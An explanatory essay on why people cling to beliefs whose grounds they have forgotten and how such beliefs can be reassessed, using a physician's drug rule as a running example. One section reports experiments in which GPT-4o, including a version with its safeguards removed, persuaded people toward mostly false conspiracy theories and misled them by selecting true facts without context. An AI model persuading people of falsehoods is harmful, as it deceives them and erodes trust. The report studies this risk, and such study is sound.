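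The economic comparison has limits. People can't usually adopt a belief just because it would benefit them, and someone offered £1,000 to believe that the Earth is flat could only pretend. The drawbacks of changing a belief are more likely to act indirectly, by affecting which evidence people look for and how soon they stop looking. The theory also needs a way to measure a belief's benefits separately from whether people keep it. Otherwise, whenever someone keeps a belief, defenders of the theory can say that it must have been worth more to her.

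Newman noticed that people can understand an argument long before they accept its conclusion. A quick reasoner may see the answer to a complicated problem in a moment, yet "it takes years for him to embrace it as a truth" and give it a place among the other things he knows. Newman himself first doubted whether the Church of England's position was tenable in 1839, when he was an Anglican clergyman, but he did not become a Roman Catholic until 1845. He lost his Oxford fellowship and many friendships by converting. The prospect of those losses might explain the delay, but so might the number of other beliefs he had to rethink. Newman also suspected that when people suddenly lose a belief for no reason they can name, the cause may be a change in their age, company or occupation.

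### Does discomfort make people defend their beliefs?

The best-known psychological explanation of such resistance is cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts or act against their beliefs, and try to remove the inconsistency. Someone who has made sacrifices for a principle might therefore defend it against the evidence to avoid concluding that the sacrifices were pointless.

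In a standard test of the theory, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Those who feel free to refuse should change their opinions more than those who are told to write it, because they can't excuse the essay by saying they had no choice. A 1983 experiment with only ten students in each group found a very large difference of 2.4 standard deviations.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and used 3,822 in the main analysis. In most laboratories, students wrote essays arguing for higher tuition fees. Average approval of the policy afterwards was 2.60 among students who had been reminded that they could refuse, and 2.66 among those who had not. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence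 interval −0.10 to 0.04), so the experiment detected no effect of having a choice, although the reminder did make students feel freer. A third group, who wrote about other topics, averaged 2.14, so writing the essay had a small effect (*d* = 0.26).

Students who argued against their own views reported more discomfort, as Festinger would have predicted. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students approved of the policy less, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discomfort changed their minds. Perhaps the firmest opponents were both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues note that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Similarly, in the firefighter experiments, explaining a belief made it last longer.

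Critics replied that even the students who were told to write felt moderately free, so they too may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that students in that group reported feeling even freer in nine earlier experiments, and the researchers who ran them still counted the results as support for the theory. Most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people in each condition. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove dissonance theory, which also rests on other kinds of experiment. But they warn that the theory allows people to reduce dissonance in so many ways that almost any result could be made to fit it.

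The famous real-life example is also much weaker evidence than it once seemed. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither happened. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, though they had previously avoided publicity.

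Thomas Kelly, in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), compared this account with newly opened archives, including the researchers' notes. (Kelly is an independent researcher, not the philosopher who wrote on dogmatism.) Martin's group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed, by writing to magazines, planning a book and pressing their message on visiting teenagers. The researchers had also joined the group under false pretences and influenced what it did. Members believed that Riecken had special spiritual standing and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation, left the house, and came back declaring that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had saved the world only after he returned.

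Kelly grants that some members kept believing for several days. But the group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. The 24 volumes of her later teachings never mention the prophecy. Kelly found no formal retraction by Martin's chief supporters, Charles and Lillian Laughead, though silence is weak evidence of what they privately thought. Martin and the Laugheads still believed in aliens and psychic messages. They seem to have dropped the prediction that had publicly failed and kept the beliefs that no date could test, much as Quine would have expected.

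The archives do contain an example of what a person can lose by changing his mind. Charles Laughead, a physician, had lost his university job for promoting the prophecy. That night he told Riecken, "I've cut every bridge," and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken, a researcher, had asked him for reassurance, so his words are poor evidence of how he would have behaved if left alone. Still, his losses were real, and they are enough to explain why he might cling to a belief, without a special theory of inner discomfort. The three-belief model also works without such a theory, because a half-changed set of beliefs can be less plausible than the old one whether or not it feels unpleasant.

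### Changes that people cannot assess in advance

The model also assumes that people can tell how good the new set of beliefs would be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that sometimes they can't. The usual way to decide rationally is to estimate how likely each outcome is and how much one would value it. But Paul says that someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, and that having one may change what she cares about. Joining or leaving a religion can be similar.

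Asking people who have already changed may not settle the matter. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire and whose vampire friends all say they love it. They might love it only because they have become vampires. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of trying to predict how much they will enjoy it.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replies that a person can treat her ignorance of her future values like any other uncertainty. Suppose someone is thinking of leaving her church. From what she knows of similar people who have left, she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value her new life at +10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −5, compared with staying. Leaving is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average, and she can work this out even if she can't imagine the new life.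 Paul worries that people who follow this approach would base some of their most personal decisions on statistics about strangers.

Pettigrew's reply deals well with not knowing what the new life will be like, but it gives less guidance when the person's present and future values conflict. She may think now that leaving would be a betrayal, but know that afterwards she would think it the best thing she ever did. Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to both opinions, but there is no obvious way to decide how much. The physician is in an easier position because she wants to avoid harming her patients, and she will still want that if she changes her mind about D, her teacher and the manufacturer all at once.

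Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire new values gradually, without the single leap that Paul describes. A student might take a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, although she can't yet hear why. At first she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake. As she learns to listen, she understands better what she was hoping for, and she can stop at any point if she doesn't find it.

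## How can someone reassess a principle whose grounds are lost?

Although the physician has forgotten the trial and the teacher, she can reassess her rule about drug D gradually, like Callard's music student. She can make the rule precise enough to test, search for its origins, and work out how far to trust it if she can't find them. She can also decide what would change her mind before she looks at new evidence.

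### Stating the rule and looking for its source

"D does older patients more harm than good" is too vague to test. If some older patients did well on D, she could say that they weren't really old, or that the harm would come later. A better version is "Among patients over 75, more will die or need hospital treatment within a year on the usual dose of D than on the standard alternative." She may be less sure of this than of the vague rule, because she can't remember the ages of the patients who led her to that rule.

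She then looks for her grounds by reading her notes from medical school, writing to her old teacher, and searching for trials of D published before she adopted the rule. If she recognises the trial and the teacher confirms his story, she can go back to 16 to 1 and check whether anyone has since discredited either. A trial published later can't have been among her grounds, so it counts as new evidence.

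Reasons will also come to mind as she searches. She may think of ageing kidneys, which clear D slowly, and feel that this must be why she adopted the rule. She could be right, but people very easily produce reasons for a view, even one they never held.

### Choice blindness

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly switch what people have chosen and then ask them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these experiments, in which people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photo they had rejected. They missed 87% of the switches at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

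In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, for example that governments ought to be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime. A hidden paper slip then came away from the form and reversed the meaning of two statements. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversal. In 53% of cases, three raters who didn't know the original answers all agreed that the person had argued for the opposite view at least once. Even when people had given the most extreme ratings, they failed to correct about a third of the reversals.

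Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people fail to notice the switch. Their 41 participants chose between colour photographs, and a computer swapped eight of each person's choices. People later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't mentioned. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they said anything. But in a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, people later identified only 20 of 68 unmentioned swaps.

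Some of Hall's participants may therefore have noticed more than they admitted, although he and his colleagues gave them several chances to say so afterwards. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in their altered answers even when they seemed not to have noticed the change. But of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. There is strong evidence that people can defend a choice they never made, but weaker evidence that they mistake these defences for their real reasons.

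The physician can't tell whether she is remembering the kidney argument or inventing it, so she should record it as a new argument, with today's date. It may still be good. If she finds measurements showing that older patients clear D half as fast as younger ones, they count as evidence regardless of what first persuaded her. If she has only a plausible story, its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

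### How often have her old rules been right?

If the search fails, she can treat the rule as a report from her younger self and ask how reliable that self was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* compares this to reading a thermometer, which people trust only as far as they think it is accurate. It describes the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush's rule that if someone believes a claim to degree *x*, and claims that she believes to degree *x* are true with probability *y*, then her credence in that claim should be *y*.

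The physician lists 20 old rules whose grounds she can still trace and checks each against the best current evidence. The evidence supports 15 of them, so she should be 75% confident in a rule of this kind, which is odds of 3 to 1. She should use these odds instead of her 16 to 1, because multiplying the two would count the same forgotten evidence twice.

A new study then favours D, with a likelihood ratio of 1/6. Her odds on the rule fall from 3:1 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. If she had kept her old confidence, her odds would have fallen from 16:1 to 16:6, or 73%, and she would still have believed the rule.

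The usual objection to matching confidence to a track record is that it makes the evidence itself irrelevant. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, Anton correctly and Ana incorrectly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Anton's better reasoning makes no difference to his confidence. The objection matters less for the physician, who no longer has her evidence to reason from.

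Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* objects to comparing memory to testimony. In one example, a detective tells the police chief that Professor Plum is the murderer, but doesn't recall the clues at the time. The chief needs some reason to trust the detective. Barnett argues that the justification for the detective's own belief still depends on whether the clues were good. The detective would be in the chief's position only if he also forgot his conclusion and later read it in his diary. The physician never forgot her conclusion, so on this view she isn't relying on testimony. Barnett may be right about what justifies her belief, but evidence she can't recall won't help her decide how much a new study should change it.

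### Is the sample a fair guide?

Because twenty rules is a small sample, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 53% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval), which would put her between 16% and 57% after the new study. That whole range is still below 73%.

A larger worry is that the rules a person can trace to their grounds may be better than the rules she can't, which would make them a poor guide to the rest. She can trace a rule that came from a famous trial, but probably not one she picked up over lunch. To reduce this problem, she could pick at random from the rules whose origins she has forgotten and check whether current evidence supports them, though researchers may not have studied them all.

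The sample should also resemble the rule about D. People's reliability varies with their confidence, and very confident people tend to be overconfident, so she should choose rules she holds about as firmly as this one. Prohibitions may be wrong more often than other rules, because following them prevents the experience that would correct them. If eight of her 20 rules are prohibitions and only four of those hold up, she should perhaps give the rule about D an even chance of being right, though eight rules are very weak evidence.

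Someone else should do the marking, or she should use published reviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable and checks his past decisions by how confident he feels about them. He gives himself an excellent record and concludes that he is reliable after all.

Studies of medical reversals offer a rough comparison. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers ten years of articles in leading cancer journals. Of 495 randomised trials of established practices, it counts 64, or 13%, as reversals, meaning that the trial's results went against the practice and no systematic review contradicted them. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals. However, researchers may prefer to test practices they already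 doubt, and trials of treatments doctors use provide little evidence about treatments they avoid.

### Deciding in advance what would change her mind

Before reading the new study, the physician should decide what result would lead her to prescribe D. Suppose she thinks giving a harmful drug is twice as bad as withholding a helpful one. She should then prescribe D once her credence in the rule falls below one third, or odds of 1 to 2. That takes evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1/6 if her odds start at 3 to 1, and below 1/32 if they start at 16 to 1.

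She should also estimate how likely each result is. If she thinks the study has a 10% chance of favouring D if her rule is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong, a result in D's favour has a ratio of 1/6. The opposite result has a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and would raise her credence from 75% to about 87%. If she writes both figures down, she will find it harder to dismiss a result she dislikes or overrate one she likes.

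She can also list the faults that would make her disregard the study, such as the wrong dose, and check for them whatever the result. If she later finds a fault that isn't on her list, she should ask whether it would have bothered her if the study had supported her rule.

### Trying what the rule forbids

The physician can't learn from her own patients, because she never gives D to the older ones. If no good study exists, records from hospitals that do give it to older patients may help. If they don't, someone has to give D to a limited number of older patients and watch what happens.

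Suppose 20% of such patients have a serious bleed if her rule is right and 5% do if it is wrong. Each patient without a bleed then multiplies her odds that the rule is right by a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and each patient with one multiplies them by 4. If she started at odds of 3 to 1, eleven patients without a bleed would lower her confidence in the rule to 31%, enough to change what she prescribes. If she started at 16 to 1, it would take 21 patients without a bleed. A single bleed would cancel out about eight patients without one.

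She shouldn't try this alone while she is 75% confident that D is harmful. Such a trial needs the patients' consent, close monitoring, a comparison group and an ethics committee's approval. Personal rules are easier to test. Someone who never lends money to relatives can lend a cousin £50 that she can afford to lose, though a cousin who repays £50 might not repay £5,000.

### Finding what else depended on the rule

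If the physician gives up the rule, she also has to search for the beliefs she based on it, which a reason maintenance system would find automatically. She could start with her actions, which are easier to remember than her reasoning. Perhaps she puts older patients on a more expensive drug, warns students about D, and ignores the manufacturer's leaflets.

For each, she can ask whether she would still do it if she had never believed that D was harmful. The expensive drug may have other advantages. But if she thought the manufacturer dishonest only because it denied that D was harmful, she should now trust it more. She should make this correction before she judges the next study of D, because she could otherwise dismiss the study as dishonest and return to the old rule.

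### Reflective equilibrium

No trial can test a moral principle such as "doctors must never deceive patients." To reassess such principles, philosophers most often use reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. The encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium* traces the method to Nelson Goodman's 1955 work on logic. Goodman held that people justify inferences by rules, and justify the rules by whether they fit the inferences people accept. For example, the rule that whatever has always happened will continue implies that a man who has woken up every morning for 90 years will do so forever. Nobody accepts that, so the rule needs changing. Conversely, someone who feels that a coin is due to land tails after five heads may give up that feeling because it conflicts with well-supported rules of probability.

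John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, he started from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Even the firmest of these are only "provisional fixed points". In the narrow version, people find principles that fit their existing judgments and make only small changes. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change their minds completely.

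Suppose the physician learned as a student that doctors must always tell patients the whole truth, and has forgotten why. She is sure it's wrong to hide a diagnosis from a patient who asks for it. But she also thinks it's wrong to recite survival figures to someone who has asked not to hear them. She therefore changes the principle to "never deceive patients, and tell them what they want to know."

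Then the physician meets a widow with dementia who asks every morning where her husband is, and grieves again whenever someone tells her he is dead. The new principle seems to require telling her. The physician asks why honesty matters. A kind evasion may be acceptable here if honesty matters because patients need the truth to make decisions, but perhaps not if it matters because families must be able to trust what doctors say. The physician may have to change the principle again or accept an answer she dislikes.

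She can do all this without recovering her original grounds. Some philosophers would object to her starting from judgments she can't support. Gerald Gaus, for instance, endorses W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian's view that rational people drop a belief when they look for evidence for it and find none. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium don't require judgments to have such support at the outset, because they think people should work out what counts as good support during the process, not before it.

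Richard Brandt objected that people's confidence in their initial moral beliefs is no reason to think those beliefs are credible, and that making them consistent might produce only a coherent fiction. Defenders of wide reflection answer that it exposes beliefs to every kind of criticism, including evidence about bias. One study found that the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and someone who knows this can reconsider the cases in a different order.

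If a physician has followed a principle for 30 years, it has probably shaped her judgments about cases, so their agreement with it is weak support. This problem is more serious when the principle's original grounds are lost. Norman Daniels proposed testing principles against background theories that rest on other judgments, which is a partial remedy. The physician could also ask people who never learned the principle, such as patients' families, what they think of the same cases.

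### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect an unreasonable preference for things as they are. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks reducing it would also be bad, she needs to explain why the present amount happens to be about right, since most possible amounts are not the best. If she can't, she has reason to suspect she is biased towards the status quo.

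Their main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many who oppose it would also oppose making people less intelligent. Opposing both changes might be reasonable if any change would be expensive or risky. For instance, the United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better.

To take such costs into account, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. Should they poison the water again to prevent this? If not, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

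The test also works on smaller matters. Suppose a hospital ward allows visitors for two hours a day and nobody remembers why. If the staff oppose both one hour and three, they should be able to explain why two hours is better than either.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, replies that preferring the status quo can be fully rational, because people can have reason to favour valuable things that already exist. He treats failing the reversal test as fallible evidence of bias. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose. The test requires a quantity that people can increase or decrease, so it can't easily assess a rule such as "never deceive a patient".

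Forgetting weakens the test further, because the staff may fail it either because there was never a good reason for two hours or because they have forgotten it. Failing should prompt them to look for a reason or try three hours for a month, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

### What to write down

The physician can make her next revision easier by recording her reasons when she adopts a rule, as Leibniz advised. Like the detective's diary, a note containing only her conclusion would leave her dependent on her past reliability. A useful note would include:

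- the precise rule, the date and her credence
- each source, with enough detail to recognise it in a retraction notice, and her estimate of its likelihood ratio
- whether the sources are independent, for example whether the teacher had read the trial
- what result would change her mind
- what else she does because of the rule

Notes on 300 rules would take 25 hours at five minutes each, and she would have to keep them up to date. She could write notes only for rules that affect many patients or could do serious harm, and for prohibitions, which her own experience is unlikely to correct.

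Writing can also make a belief harder to give up, as it did for the students who explained the firefighters' success. The physician may therefore do better to record what she read and who told her than to write an essay on why D must be harmful. She should also make the note straight away, because if she waits ten years, she may write down reasons she has only just thought of.

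## Which methods have changed entrenched beliefs in experiments?

Psychologists have also tried to change the minds of people who, unlike a physician who keeps good notes, were not looking for their own mistakes. Several methods worked, but the opinions they changed were often ones that the researchers had planted minutes earlier, and few studies followed participants for more than a few months.

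### Help after a retraction

In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) gave 366 people an invented study in which risk-takers made better firefighters, then admitted that they had made it up. They measured each person's opinion on a seven-point scale before the invented study, after it, after the retraction and at the end. After the retraction, 251 people (68.5%) still favoured risk-takers more than they had at the start.

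Everyone then received one of four treatments at random. One group had to write at least three arguments that cautious firefighters do better. A second read three such arguments, which Siebert and Siebert call counter-speech. A third had awareness training, a short text that described belief perseverance and warned against it. The control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Among the 251 people whose opinions had persisted, the control group ended 1.19 points above their original opinion. The group that wrote arguments ended 0.78 points above, the awareness training group 0.76 above, and the group that read arguments 0.12 below.

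Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, repeated the experiment with 876 young adults in Britain and a real issue, whether companies do better when employees work remotely. After the retraction, 364 people (42%) kept a biased opinion. Siebert and Siebert suggest that this figure was lower than in their 2023 study because most people already had views on remote work. But the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because they counted a shift of 0.2 points as bias in 2023 and required 0.5 in 2024.

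| Treatment | Points above original opinion at the end | Reduction in bias against the control group (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.41 | |
| Awareness training | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Counter-speech | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Both | 0.11 | 1.45 |

These effects are large, but the typical participant finished the whole experiment in about 20 minutes, so it did not measure how long they last.

Counter-speech may also have worked less well than it seems. Awareness training contains no evidence about remote work, so people who respond to it properly should return to their original opinion. But the 2024 counter-speech used real surveys and research, so anyone who completely dismissed the invented article and then read this good evidence for office work should have ended up more in favour of offices than at the start.

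Suppose the physician hears that her trial was fabricated but stays at 16 to 1. A colleague then shows her sound new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/8, and she drops to 2 to 1. She is still counting the trial, though she may seem to have corrected her mistake because the retraction alone should have brought her to 2 to 1. With both the retraction and the new evidence, her odds should be 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

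### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment in which supporters and opponents read the same mixed studies and moved further apart. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

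Asking participants to be objective didn't help. They still rated studies that supported their views more highly and became more extreme in those views, as did participants given no special instructions. Participants who imagined the opposite result did neither.

Participants already held these opinions before the experiment, some probably for years. However, the instruction only stopped the opinions from becoming more extreme, and the researchers measured this in a single session. It didn't turn supporters of capital punishment into opponents, and it shouldn't have, because the evidence was mixed.

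The method favours neither side, so it should help the physician whether her rule is right or wrong.

In the 2023 firefighter experiment, Siebert and Siebert found that writing arguments for the opposite conclusion reduced the bias by *d* = 0.43, compared with 1.36 for reading such arguments. They suggest that some people may not have made the effort, or may have struggled to think of anything convincing.

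### Explaining how a policy works

People tend to think they understand things better than they do, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They often discover it only when they try to explain those things. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, people rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Others who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not become more moderate.

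Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered replications in 2021, with just over a thousand participants in total. Explaining a policy made people less confident that they understood it, as in the original study, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

So the exercise seems to show people the limits of their understanding without changing what they support. Keeping the same position can be reasonable. A physician who can't explain how D harms older patients may still have good evidence from a trial that it does. A moderate position also isn't always more accurate than an extreme one, so even the original result would not have shown that people's opinions had improved.

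### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, political campaigners try to change long-standing attitudes by visiting voters at home, asking about their views without judging them, and exchanging personal stories. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in Miami in a study published in 2016. Canvassers spoke with 501 voters, some about transgender people for about ten minutes and the rest about recycling. In later surveys, the first group was less prejudiced against transgender people, and the difference lasted at least three months.

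In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three larger experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no effect on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters, exclusionary attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. In the other two experiments, on attitudes towards transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

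An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is very small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen voter who had the full conversation would be more accepting than one who did not about 52% of the time. But the voters had formed these attitudes themselves, and the change lasted through months of ordinary life. Researchers who find much larger effects in the laboratory often don't check whether they last.

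It is harder to say whether the voters' opinions became more accurate. The surveys measured only which way opinions moved, and although some prejudice rests on false beliefs, how a country should treat unauthorised immigrants is partly a question of values.

### Conversations with AI about conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory usually includes factual claims that someone can check. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, which argued against it and answered the evidence they had given. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

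The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers later had to correct the paper because they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and an error in their code had added extra rows to the public data, as Phelan explained in a news release from the journal's publisher. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers and the reduction is still about 20%.

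*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| Change to the conversation | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its answers short | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
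| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Of the changes tested, only removing evidence clearly weakened the AI's effect on beliefs. Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which did little. Each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of about half the effect or more, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

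The researchers also tested whether participants had come to doubt the theory itself or only the evidence they had cited for it. Some participants rated a version of the theory that left out that evidence. Their belief in this version fell by 13.3 points, so they had become less confident in the theory itself.

In a second experiment, with 903 people, participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message written for the individual reduced belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, while most of the others still thought their theory was more likely true than false.

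In the canvassing experiments, arguments alone had no effect, but stories helped. The reverse was true for conspiracy theories. One possible reason is that attitudes towards immigrants depend less on factual claims that evidence could overturn than conspiracy beliefs do. Another is that the AI answered each person's own reasons with detailed information, which a canvasser can rarely do. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish the reason.

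### Are these beliefs really entrenched?

Many of the beliefs in these experiments were older and stronger than the planted opinions about firefighters. In the second 2026 experiment, conversations reduced belief by 9.8 points more than the control chat did among people who called the theory very important to their worldview, and by 14.7 points more among everyone else. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

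Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, doubt that the original study tested beliefs that mattered much to people. Its most common topic was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which affects few people's lives today. The researchers therefore tested conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.1 points after a conversation with a chatbot and rose by 0.8 points in the control group, a difference of *d* = 0.63.

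Belief fell by about 13 points when Ballot and colleagues told participants that the chatbot was human, although they had expected people to take correction better from a machine. This comparison left out 87 people who suspected that they weren't talking to a human and who might have been harder to persuade. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found the method about equally effective whether the chatbot was described as a machine or a human. Neither result suggests that the method works because people defer to machines.

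Other experiments have tried the method on older prejudices and newer rumours. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* reports a study of 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A conversation with an AI substantially reduced their belief, and those who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports experiments with 1,514 people in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and shortly after the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers found that a chatbot could counter conspiracy theories about both events, although nobody could have believed these theories for long.

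Even an old conspiracy theory differs from a principle like the physician's, because someone can stop believing that NASA faked the Moon landings without doing anything differently. If the physician gives up her rule, she has to change what she prescribes and accept that she may have denied patients a useful drug for ten years.

### The same method can spread falsehoods

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether an AI could talk people into false beliefs as well as out of them. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

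In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief almost as much, by 11.9 points. In both experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments more highly when it promoted the theory, and said it gave them more new information.

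People who are persuaded by a chatbot have learned very little about whether its conclusion is true. If it could argue the physician out of her rule as easily as further into it, then she is about as likely to be persuaded whether the conclusion is true or false, so she needs to check the evidence it gave her.

Some results favoured the truth. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. After the AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level.

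Simply telling the AI to use only accurate information made a larger difference. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. The increase was small partly because the AI sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did comply, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which checking each statement separately would not reveal.

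The size of a change in belief is therefore a poor measure of how much the belief has improved. Awareness training and considering the opposite have an advantage because neither involves telling people what to conclude. The benefit of counter-speech and AI conversations depends on the quality of the information in them.

### Making a correction last

People can accept a correction but return to the old belief as they forget the correction. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the form of a correction affects this. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines, such as one claiming that Virginia received more federal money than any other state. They then saw corrections of some false headlines. One kind repeated the false claim and labeled it false, another gave only the true claim (that California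 received the most), and a third gave the false claim followed by the true one. Participants rated the headlines again immediately afterward, and once more after either a week (351 people) or a month (369 people).

Every kind of correction reduced belief in the false claim at first, then lost some of its effect. Repeating the false claim didn't do the harm some psychologists had feared. Right after the correction, the two formats that repeated it reduced belief more than the true version alone. After a week or a month, people who had seen both versions of a claim believed the false one least, by at least 0.21 standard deviations. They had also looked at the correction for 16 seconds instead of 8, which may explain part of the advantage.

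Whether people recognised that a headline had been corrected mattered most. If they were certain of this both immediately and a month later, their belief in the headline stayed more than a standard deviation below its starting level. If they were certain at first but not a month later, their belief returned to about its starting level. This is a correlation, and people may more easily remember corrections they found convincing.

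The best way to remind people of an error may depend on how well they remember it. *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* (Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of reminder shown before a correction. One was the whole false headline, and the other was the headline with a missing detail that people were asked to recall. According to Wahlheim and colleagues, people remembered more accurately with the whole headline if they had seen it twice before, and with the incomplete one if they had seen the headline once.

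These headlines were mostly unfamiliar, and nobody had spent ten years relying on them. Still, the results suggest that the physician should keep both her old rule and the new one in her notes, with the correction between them: "I used to think D harmed older patients. The trial behind this was fabricated." If the old rule later comes to mind and seems true, she will have a better chance of remembering why she dropped it.

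### Frequent small revisions

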